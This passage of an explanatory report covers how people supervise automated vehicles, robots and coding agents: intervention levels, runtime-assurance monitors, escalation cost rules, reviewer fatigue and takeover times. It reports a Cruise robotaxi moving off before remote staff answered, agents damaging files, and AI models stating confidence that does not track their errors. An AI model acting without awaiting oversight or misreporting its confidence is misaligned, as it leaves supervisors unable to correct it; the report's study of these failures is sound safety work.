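| 1 | Pauses the machine or rejects a decision, then lets it resume | Stop automatic parking until some children have passed | Delay one order until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes detailed control for a while, or alters the decision in hand | Drive past a construction site | Enter special requirements caused by an emergency |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the present case | Slow down through attractive scenery | Stop certain goods from counting as a priority |
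| 4 | Makes such a change as an experiment and watches the result | Raise an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed | Avoid a route to see whether rush-hour deliveries get faster |
| 5 | Makes a change that applies to a later period or to a type of future case | Reduce garden watering for several days | Hold certain orders until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes or cases and allows for side effects | Delay several power-hungry jobs in a home until the sun is out | Hold an order until a court rules, though other deliveries depend on it |

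The effects are also harder to observe at the higher levels. A single problem can involve several levels. If a pump's pressure fluctuates and software warns that the pump is about to fail, the plant operator can ignore the warning (level 1) or raise the amount of fluctuation that counts as normal (level 3). The operator can also check whether the new threshold would have missed past failures (level 4).

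Taking the wheel ranks low on Herrmann's scale because driving relies on habits, but the scale doesn't measure the unbroken attention that driving needs. Writing a rule may take more thought than a short drive, and still save effort if it replaces many drives. Herrmann derived the scale's levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them on anyone.

Herrmann also lists what an interface for these interventions must provide. It must give people a selective view of what the machine is doing, and it should offer or suggest possible steps. People must be able to start an intervention quickly, see clearly when it begins and ends, and undo its effects. The system should record what they did and let them add their reasons. It should also let them choose which part of the process to change. In the parking example, the driver could stand in front of the tree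 so that the sensors detect an obstacle, tell the car to turn earlier this time, or press a button at each change of direction.

Finally, the machine should go back to normal by itself after a correction. Some lorry drivers switch off their automatic braking near motorway slip roads because cars joining just in front of them trigger it unnecessarily, and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the braking for a preset time and signals when it returns. How long a correction should last is harder to decide when the hazard has no obvious end. Herrmann knew of single features like this, such as the party setting on a heating system, but of no complete intervention interface.

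Some designers have begun to develop selective views. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, designed a display for a fighter pilot who supervises several drones. It always shows the plan's expected chance of success, how well the plan meets its objectives and how risky it is, with coloured icons for problems in areas such as timing. The pilot clicks to see details such as the state of an engine. If an enemy missile system appears near the target, the software shows alternative plans side by side. One plan might be more likely to succeed but also more likely to lose drones, and the pilot decides which matters more.

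Fighter pilots helped develop this display but had not yet evaluated it. It also relies on the planning software's own estimates, so if the software underestimates the danger to the drones, both numbers the pilot is choosing between will be wrong.

### One blocked street at three levels

An example with invented figures shows the difference that the level of correction makes. A removal van blocks most of a street for two hours. Twelve delivery vehicles from the same fleet are due to use the street in that time, one every ten minutes. The first is already behind the van.

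If the supervisor drives each vehicle past the van, they need 30 seconds to understand the scene and 90 seconds to drive, making about one small correction to the steering or speed every second. If they choose a path instead, they spend 15 seconds looking at the scene and 5 seconds picking one of the options on the screen, and the vehicle then drives the path itself.

The supervisor spends a minute deciding which stretch of the street to close to the fleet and when to reopen it. Finding a path for the vehicle already in the street takes another 20 seconds. The other eleven vehicles take a detour that adds three minutes to each journey.

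| Intervention | Supervisor's time | Human decisions | Extra driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive each vehicle by hand | 24 minutes | About 1,080 small corrections | None |
| Choose a path for each vehicle | 4 minutes | 12 | None |
| Close the street to the fleet | 1 minute 20 seconds | 3 | 33 minutes |

Closing the street takes 80 seconds however many vehicles are coming, while choosing paths takes 20 seconds per vehicle, so choosing paths is quicker for fewer than four vehicles. Someone also has to reopen the street. If the van leaves after 35 minutes and nobody does, eight vehicles will detour unnecessarily, adding 24 minutes of driving in total.

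These totals apply only if every vehicle can pass the van safely once it has a path and the supervisor always picks a good one. Experiments are needed to test whether people who decide at a higher level save effort without giving up protection.

Fleets do close roads, and on a much larger scale. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle regulator banned Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had driven into construction zones. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reported that the regulator called the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market. The company described its freeway operations as "temporarily restricted" (Digital Journal, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). A closure like this applies even if a car fails to recognise a work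 zone or ask for help with one, but it also takes the cars off the stretches of freeway where they were driving well.

### When the vocabulary runs out

A supervisor who can only give commands is limited to what the commands can express. In Playbook, the designers decide the lowest level at which a person can give orders. The lowest-level order might be "achieve this speed" in one application and "move to this position" in another. The supervisor of the second system cannot ask for a particular speed. Users of the prototype also could not add a new type of mission, although Miller and colleagues intended to allow it.

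Even if supervisors can say anything to a robot in ordinary language, it can do only what it has learned. Shi and colleagues pointed out that RT-H accepted only a fixed set of spatial movements, whereas their own robot could respond to "use the sponge to open the bag wider". It could do so only because they had trained its lower layer on a wide range of corrections. They watched the robot fail, noted what they wished they could tell it, and added demonstrations of those movements to the training data. For the bag alone, the data contained about 1,200 different instructions.

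Belkhale and colleagues found that more detailed instructions, such as "move arm forward slowly" instead of "move arm forward", give the lower layer more guidance but are harder for the upper layer to predict. A longer list of possible commands would presumably also take a human supervisor longer to search, so using commands would save less time.

The usual reply is to offer several levels of control and reserve the lower ones for unusual cases. Herrmann's taxonomy includes taking direct control, and he wants an interface to offer every level that suits the application. Waymo similarly restricts who can move a stopped car. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only its Event Response Team in the United States, which deals with crashes and safety incidents, could do so. The team might be able to move a car out of the lane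 if it had stopped because it mistook steam for a wall, but 2 mph would be too slow for the car to finish its journey.

People who give this reply partly concede the case for manual takeover, because they accept that commands will sometimes fail. The two sides still disagree about how much direct control to keep, who should have it, and how often those people should expect to use it.

van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, compared levels for a person supervising uncrewed naval boats. In one design, the software suggested tasks and the person chose among them. In the other, the person set goals and the software began carrying out tasks, which the person could then interrupt. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that became steadily more urgent, and neither design was clearly preferable throughout.

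The team then combined the levels of automation. The software gathers and interprets information, though the person can look at the unfiltered data. It ranks possible actions and explains its reasons. It carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats apart, but needs the person's approval for actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict. Two more experts assessed this version, and the level of automation they preferred depended on the stage of the decision. The opinions of four people are a reasonable guide to what to build next, but they can't show that mixing levels leads to better decisions.

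Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that mixed levels can also cause mode confusion, in which the supervisor loses track of who controls what. In their detailed design, a safety-critical action goes ahead when the person approves it or when a visible countdown runs out. A busy supervisor who believes the boat will wait for an answer may therefore approve the action by not responding.

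## The case for machines that correct themselves and ask less often

Machines can produce questions faster than people can answer them, so a countdown can run out while the supervisor is busy. Some designers treat human attention as the scarcest part of the system. They want a machine to catch its own errors, fall back to a safe state when it cannot continue, and ask a person only when the answer is worth the interruption.

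Software agents show what can happen when a machine asks too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. Prompts can't protect users who switch them off, although reports of damage can't show how much damage the prompts prevented.

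### Runtime assurance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a dive, losing more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times, but the pilot couldn't hear. At about the third call, the Auto GCAS system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues use the case to introduce runtime assurance in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

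In this approach, a complex primary controller operates the machine. It may be a learned control policy or, as in the F-16, a human pilot. A monitor checks the machine's state and hands control to a simple backup controller before the machine crosses a safety limit. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Other designs alter the primary controller's command as little as possible instead of replacing it.

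The backup can be far less capable than the primary controller. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it only has to be simple, verified and able to keep the system safe or make it safe again. A program that can only brake can protect a vehicle whose driving software is too complex to verify. Engineers can also update the driving software without verifying the braking program again.

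The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no amount of braking will save it. They use a function *h* of the machine's state *x*, which is zero or positive as long as the backup can keep the machine within its limits. With ε for a safety margin, the switching condition is

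command = backup's command if *h*(*x*) < ε, and the primary controller's command otherwise.

For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, *h* can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. With *d* for the distance to the obstacle, *v* for the speed and *a* for the braking deceleration,

*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*a*).

Suppose a delivery vehicle approaches the removal van at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. When the van is 30 metres away, *h* is 20 metres and the driving software stays in control.

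The margin allows for movement between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual method, which multiplies the fastest rate at which the state can change by the time between checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the driving software is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, *h* falls by about 1.4 metres between checks. A margin of 2 metres covers this, so the backup starts braking when the van is less than 12 metres away.

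A monitor that waited until 8 metres to act would be useless, even though the vehicle would not yet have touched anything. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) calls it a common error to confuse states within the limits with states from which the backup can recover.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the vehicle. On a wet road that halved the braking force, the vehicle would need 20 metres to stop. The monitor would still switch to the backup at 12 metres, so the vehicle would hit the van at about 23 km/h. Engineers can plan for the worst plausible road instead, but the backup will then interrupt more often on dry days.

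If a machine's movements are too complicated for anyone to write down a usable *h*, the monitor can simulate the backup while the machine runs. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews one such method, called gatekeeper, which calculates how long the primary controller could continue and still leave time for a safe switch. When that time is zero, the backup takes over.

None of this uses the supervisor's attention. But a monitor protects only against hazards that someone has expressed as a limit. For example, a vehicle may ignore a police officer's raised hand while keeping a safe distance from everything around it, and a monitor that checks only distance would not intervene.

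### Why stopping is not always safe

A backup controller needs a fallback, meaning a safe state or simple behaviour the machine can adopt when it can't go on and has no usable answer from a human. For a car, the fallback is usually to stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it may circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft may move into a safe orbit.

Road engineers call the fallback state a minimal risk condition. Typically the car slows down, pulls over, stops and turns on its hazard lights. Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that "minimal" means only the lowest risk available in the circumstances, which may still be too high. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that stopping without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

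*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects cases in which stopping caused trouble. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time on narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked the traffic lanes. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In 2026, a car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the car aside by hand. These cases show that the safety of a fallback depends on who else needs the road. They don't show how often stopping does harm, because the collection leaves out stops that prevented a crash.

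Stopping may also just postpone the need for human attention. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 requires human involvement before the vehicle resumes.

Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a car might stop, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and a passenger's behaviour. A remote operator, who may have had little to do until then, must work out which reason applies and then decide whether the car can rejoin the traffic, can only move to a better stopping place, or must wait for recovery. If many cars stop or request help at once, the requests queue up, as happened to Waymo during San Francisco's power cut.

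### When a question is worth asking

Passing a decision to a human is called escalation, and a simple rule for it compares two expected costs. Suppose the machine's intended action is wrong with probability *q*, a wrong action costs *L*, and a question costs *c* in delay and interruption. If the person always answers correctly, acting costs *qL* on average and asking costs *c*. The machine should therefore ask when

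*qL* > *c*, or equivalently when *q* > *c* / *L*.

The second form is a threshold on estimated risk. If a question costs £5 and scraping the van costs £1,000, the vehicle should ask whenever the estimated chance of a scrape is above 0.5%. For a wrong turn that wastes £10 of time, the threshold is 50%.

People sometimes give vague or wrong answers, which makes questions less valuable. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, include this in a rule for a robot that has just failed at a task. The robot can act on its own diagnosis of the failure or ask a person about the cause. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot has to rely on its own diagnosis after all. If that diagnosis is correct with probability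 *p*, the expected costs are

acting: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 11 = 11 − 10*p*

asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10*p*) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5*p*.

Acting and asking have equal costs when *p*, the probability that the robot is right, is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because asking would cost 5.4 and acting 7.0. One that is right 80% of the time should act, because acting would cost 3.0 and asking 4.8.

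The confidence threshold falls sharply as the penalty for asking a question rises. It is 0.82 when the penalty is 1 and 0.24 when it is 6, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask. A fixed threshold therefore transfers badly between jobs. *Value of Information* (2026) notes that engineers have to tune such thresholds by hand for each task and penalty.

The robot also has to understand the reply. Pathak and Krishna used a scripted stand-in for the human and tested several AI models as the robot's diagnostic software. When the stand-in named the cause in the same words as the robot's list of options, two of the models chose the right cause 79% and 77% of the time. When it used everyday descriptions such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", their accuracy fell to 54% and 48%. Two other models lost little or no accuracy.

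Sometimes the machine can find the answer without asking a person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled software agents that lack a fact that may be in the company's records, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the fact, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If that fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if both fail, the third has a 10% chance.

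An agent with nothing else to do should stop searching after a certain number of failures and ask its supervisor. If it has other work, it may do better to ask earlier, because it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. When several agents share one supervisor, the best time to ask also depends on the other questions waiting.

### A reviewer who tires

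Answering many questions may make a person worse at answering the next one. If a reviewer catches an error with probability *r*, asking costs *c* plus the expected loss from errors the reviewer misses, (1 − *r*)*qL*. It also has a hidden cost, *k*, because each review leaves the person more tired for later ones. The machine should now ask when

*rqL* > *c* + *k*.

Suppose an action has an 8% chance of causing a loss of 50, so its expected loss is 4, and asking a reviewer about it adds a loss of 1. A fresh reviewer who catches every error prevents the full expected loss of 4. A tired reviewer who catches one error in five prevents an expected loss of only 0.8, which is less than the loss from asking, even before counting *k*.

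*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applied this idea to coding agents. A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets it run if the score is below a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, judging that 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should be blocked. Many were deliberately hard, such as a disguised command to delete files.

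This scheme gave a penalty of 50 for letting an action run when it should be blocked, and a penalty of 1 for an unnecessary question. A chance of slightly more than 2% that an action should be blocked was therefore enough to justify a question. With a perfectly reliable reviewer, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything.

Turan then simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls with use. With ℓ for the number of reviews so far and *C* for the reviewer's capacity, the reliability is

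*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review, and catches 20% from the 65th onwards. Escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64% of actions let 42% through. The guard let some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer was less tired when checking the ones it escalated.

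| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve's slope and floor without measuring them, and the advantage of a middle rate follows from a curve of that kind. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and they can recover after a break. Turan's guard can only let an action run or escalate it, but a real guard could hold a doubtful action until someone fresh was available. Fatigue would then be a reason to delay actions instead of letting more of them run.

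Turan's idea of a reviewer who gets tired comes from Zhang and Rosewarne's *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). Their system tracks a person's workload when deciding whether the AI or the person should handle a case, and it did better than methods that assume constant human performance. Its fatigue curves draw on psychology, but the test again used modelled fatigue.

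*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a field study of people who reviewed code written by agents, found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their reviewing experience. The submissions did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so neither easier work nor general leniency explains the rise. But reviewers may have learned when to trust the agents, so the higher approval rate doesn't prove that they missed more errors. A change over many reviews also doesn't show how quickly a person tires within one shift.

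### When to take control and when to hand it back

Turan's guard judges each action separately, but errors can cluster. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the misleading result may then cause another mistake. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents.

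Suppose an agent normally makes one error every two hours, and each error raises the expected rate by 1.5 per hour, an effect that halves every 20 minutes. Right after three quick errors, the rate is 0.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 5 per hour. An hour later it has fallen to about 1.1, still about twice the normal rate. These figures are invented, but they show why a supervisor might stay in control for some time after the work looks sound again.

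Yan and colleagues found some evidence that errors cluster in the records of real agents. They analysed 163 coding sessions and 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with competing goals. In both, a model that included the history of earlier errors predicted later errors better than a matching model without it. The coding evidence is thin because the test sessions contained only 52 incidents and the labels were provisional.

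The team then simulated a project that a human or an AI could direct. Human control costs more, and each handover adds a cost, but human checks make one error less likely to lead to others. A learned policy decides how much to check and how urgently to switch control. It sets a switching rate instead of an exact time, so two switches per hour means an average wait of half an hour. The model therefore suits decisions about sustained supervision, but emergency stops need a separate mechanism.

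The policy's overall score was −93.6 when the AI started in control, compared with −98.1 when the AI kept control throughout (higher is better). When the human started in control, it was −94.7, compared with −96.0 when the human kept control throughout. In simulated runs, the policy became more likely to take control after incidents and to hand it back during quiet spells.

The amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started, the human was in charge less than 1% of the time at half the standard strength of clustering, 46% at the standard strength, and 74% at one and a half times the standard. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below the standard level to 25% above it cut the human's share from 76% to 14%. A company would need to measure the strength of clustering and the fixed cost before using the model to set a supervisor's hours.

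Yan and colleagues also assumed that the supervisor learns of incidents promptly. They acknowledge that late detection could let errors accumulate and make steady supervision more valuable. That would weaken the case for leaving the machine alone until something goes wrong.

### Robots that recover by themselves

A machine that asks less often has to be good at correcting its own mistakes, and current robots vary widely in this ability. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 simulated scenarios in which a robot had already made a mistake, such as losing its grip or reaching for the wrong object, but could still finish its task. They tested six control policies on each of two simulation platforms.

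On the LIBERO platform, one policy completed 98.8% of tasks from a normal start but only 48% from the recovery scenarios. The policy that recovered best completed 64.4% from the recovery scenarios and 94.2% from a normal start. A high success rate on ordinary tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much help a robot will need after a mistake.

On the other platform, RoboTwin, policies recovered from their own errors 15–20% of the time, while the best alternative policy recovered from the same errors 58–70% of the time. The comparison is biased towards the alternatives, because Li and colleagues took these scenarios from runs that the original policy had failed. Even so, it suggests that a robot in trouble could try a different policy before interrupting a person.

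Li and colleagues tried two remedies on the policy that had recovered 64.4% of the time. Going back 30 steps before trying again raised its success rate to 74%. Handing over for 30 steps to a controller trained on other policies' successful recoveries raised it to 71.2%. They then added a monitor, a separate AI model trained to recognise from images that an attempt had gone wrong. Using the monitor to trigger each remedy increased the rates to 77% and 75.5% respectively.

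These gains come from simulation, where going back can restore the earlier scene. A physical robot can retrace its movements, but that won't undo a spilled drink. Even with the best remedy, nearly a quarter of the attempts failed.

### Errors the machine does not notice

The main objection to this design, which also applies to remote assistance, is that a machine can't ask about an error it hasn't detected. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just hit. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the robotaxi's software classified the collision as a side impact. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the robotaxi began to pull out of the lane and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

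The robotaxi requested help but moved off without waiting for a reply. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that remote staff connected when it was already moving. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped early because it detected something abnormal in its own motion. It never detected that someone was trapped, although one of its cameras showed part of her legs. The fallback manoeuvre caused further injury because it relied on the same mistaken diagnosis as the rest of the software.

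Pathak and Krishna found a similar weakness in six open AI models that diagnosed a simulated robot's failures from camera images. One model rated its confidence at 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp. Another gave 100 every time, even when it answered that it could not determine the cause. One model chose that answer for every failed grasp when it was last in the list of options, but for only 3% to 6% of them when it was first. None of the six adjusted how often it asked questions to match the penalty for asking.

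These models were small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and the tests used only about 35 failures of each type. Stronger models may judge themselves better. But the results are a good reason not to use a machine's stated confidence to decide when it asks, unless someone has checked that the confidence predicts its errors.

Pathak and Krishna would use the machine's measured accuracy instead. Two of the models diagnosed about 32% of failed grasps correctly when they had to answer. Under the cost rule, a robot with that accuracy should ask whenever a question costs less than about 5.3 units. The robot still can't tell which of its diagnoses are wrong, but it asks about the kinds of failure it usually misdiagnoses.

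Better sensing can also reveal an error without involving a person. In the same simulation, a simple classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from force and gripper readings, while no classifier using camera images exceeded 55%. The six AI models extracted only part of this information when they received the force readings as ten lines of text. Four of them reached 46–54%, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common cause.

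A separate monitor can catch errors that the main controller misses, provided the two don't share a blind spot. The braking monitor acts because the removal van is less than 12 metres away, whatever the driving software commands. But if both rely on the same camera and detection software, both may miss the van. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the backup principle to perception and argues for different algorithms or kinds of sensor, so that one fault is less likely to make both fail.

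Even a perfect obstacle detector would miss some mistakes. A delivery vehicle may keep a safe distance from everything on its route and still leave a parcel at the wrong house, with nothing in its sensor data to make it ask for help. A person then has to notice the mistake, and needs a way to intervene without waiting for the vehicle to ask.

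## Can a supervisor take over in time?

Noticing a problem is only the first step in taking over. Suppose someone is reading in a self-driving car on a motorway when a warning sounds because roadworks have closed the lane ahead. They have to notice the warning, look at the road, work out where the cones lead, decide whether to brake or change lane, and then act. The car may then weave a little until the steering stabilises.

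A takeover prevents a crash only if the supervisor can complete the essential steps before the hazard. People who prefer that supervisors correct a system's decisions, or that systems correct themselves, doubt that there is usually enough time. Most of the evidence comes from conditional automation, in which drivers may do something else but must take over when the car issues a request. Researchers call the time between the request and the hazard the time budget.

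### When the clock stops

Takeover time normally ends when the driver acts, so it doesn't cover all six steps. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the time from the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some count it from when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

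The time drivers need to put their hands on the wheel hardly changes from one situation to another. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because the movement is largely a reflex. A driver can therefore be holding the wheel before understanding what is happening.

Recent experiments measure takeover time differently. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026) gave drivers 5 seconds and measured the time until they pressed a "takeover" button. *Highly automated driving* (2025) allowed 8 seconds and counted a button press, a pedal press or a turn of the wheel as a response. Such measures can show which drivers respond sooner, but not whether any of them had the car under control.

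In a simulator experiment with 30 people, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022) measured drivers' reaction time separately from the time they then took to control the car. The experiment varied the visibility, the gap to the vehicle in front and how that vehicle changed speed. Drivers reacted after 3.12 seconds on average, and none of the three factors significantly affected this time. But the gap and the front vehicle's changes in speed did affect how long drivers then took to control the car.

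In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how long steering takes to settle after automation switches off. They analysed 37 drivers on a simulated motorway with a 70 mph limit. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes of use. In another, it switched off when an eye tracker detected that the driver had looked away from the road ahead for ten seconds. The driver then steered for about a minute before the automation came back on.

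After about ten seconds, drivers were steering more steadily in the drive with regular handovers than in the other drive. In both drives, they took 35–40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. A car at 70 mph covers more than a kilometre in that time. It can wander slightly and still stay in its lane, but a driver who has to swerve round something in the first few seconds will do so with unsettled steering.

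The difference between the two drives is harder to interpret. The eye tracker handed control only to people looking away from the road, so the result mixes the effects of surprise and inattention. The eye tracker also changed people's behaviour. By the third time the automation cut out, about half the drivers had learned to keep it running by watching the road.

### Why the average misleads

People respond quickly in emergencies, so experiments that use emergencies give short takeover times. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied handovers without time pressure, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. Drivers who were reading took longer to respond, and their takeover times varied more.

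The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, the car travelled about 60 metres during the quickest takeover and about 800 during the slowest. The slowest driver could presumably have responded faster in an emergency. But Eriksson warned against using emergency results for everyday handovers. A lead time of around seven seconds could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly, which may be acceptable to avoid a crash but endangers others during a routine handover.

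The largest collection of results is a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues. According to Liang and colleagues' summary, the average takeover time across 520 cases was 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual cases ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers recorded.

A few drivers take much longer than the rest to take over, and an average hides this. If nine drivers in ten need 2 seconds and the tenth needs 12, the average is 3 seconds. Allowing 5 seconds would then seem more than enough, but one driver in ten would still take over too late.

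Speed can also be a bad sign. Liang and colleagues report that people with a longer time budget generally take over more slowly and do it better, while a tight budget produces fast, poor takeovers. They split the budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer.

In the compared experiments, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 more seconds for manoeuvring and regaining steady control. The total, more than 8.5 seconds, is longer than the 7 seconds that researchers commonly allow a distracted driver.

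Making every time budget very long wouldn't solve the problem either, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm, and beyond some point extra time adds little safety. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need, using signs such as where they are looking, and then add a buffer. This method still needs testing, and a wrong prediction would do most harm to the slow drivers it is meant to protect.

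Recovering attention may take much longer than starting to steer. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 review by Biondi and colleagues for the claim that people take about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task. That figure and a takeover time of under 3 seconds can both be right if people usually start driving before they have fully recovered.

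### Half a second to decide

Supervisors need time to decide even after they have looked at the situation. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, isolated the decision step. Fifty-four drivers sat at a monitor while a simulated car drove itself at up to 30 mph. A voice recommended one of two options, such as overtaking or staying behind a slow vehicle. The drivers knew the system was right 90% of the time. They had 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds after the voice finished to press one of two keys.

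The team had asked 315 other people to rate each combination of advice and action from −10 to 10, according to how much safety and time a driver would gain or lose. They used these ratings to score the drivers' choices, and compared the results with the best score a driver could expect with advice of that accuracy.

| Time to decide | Shortfall from the best possible score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 48.8% |
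| 1.5 seconds | 38.4% |
| 2.5 seconds | 24.4% |
| No limit | 15.4% |

The last row comes from a different experiment with 54 drivers, who took 3.5 seconds on average. The experiment also included systems that were right 60% or 99% of the time, so the comparison with the other rows is rough.

Drivers under time pressure relied on simple habits. They chose the cautious option more often in the overtaking and route-choice tasks, and followed the advice more closely in the collision task. One said, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." A supervisor in that position adds little protection because they will repeat any error in the advice.

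The shortfall measures how far people departed from a set of average preferences, not how often they would crash. But the task was much easier than a real takeover. The drivers only had to choose between two keys, without having to find the hazard, think of the options or steer, and half a second was still too short for a considered choice.

### The ironies of automation

Drivers in these experiments had usually been away from the controls for minutes at most, while industrial supervisors may go months without controlling a plant by hand. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not automate. Operators therefore have an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks and less practice at all of them.

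The finer parts of manual skill, such as timing and how strongly to react, fade first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct for it. After a long time spent only monitoring, an expert may perform like a novice. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because it usually happens when something is wrong with the process.

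Supervisors also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from automation must make decisions without that preparation.

Supervisors can't solve this problem by watching more carefully. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller might keep opening a valve wider to make up for a leak, so the tank level looks normal until the valve is fully open.

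If engineers installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people, a supervisor can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

Experiments show that people who have been watching automation are worse at resuming the task when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, and then made it fail. Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley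 and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload, but it also lowered situation awareness and made people worse at coping with failures. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. A design that performs better in routine use can therefore leave its supervisor less able to help when it fails.

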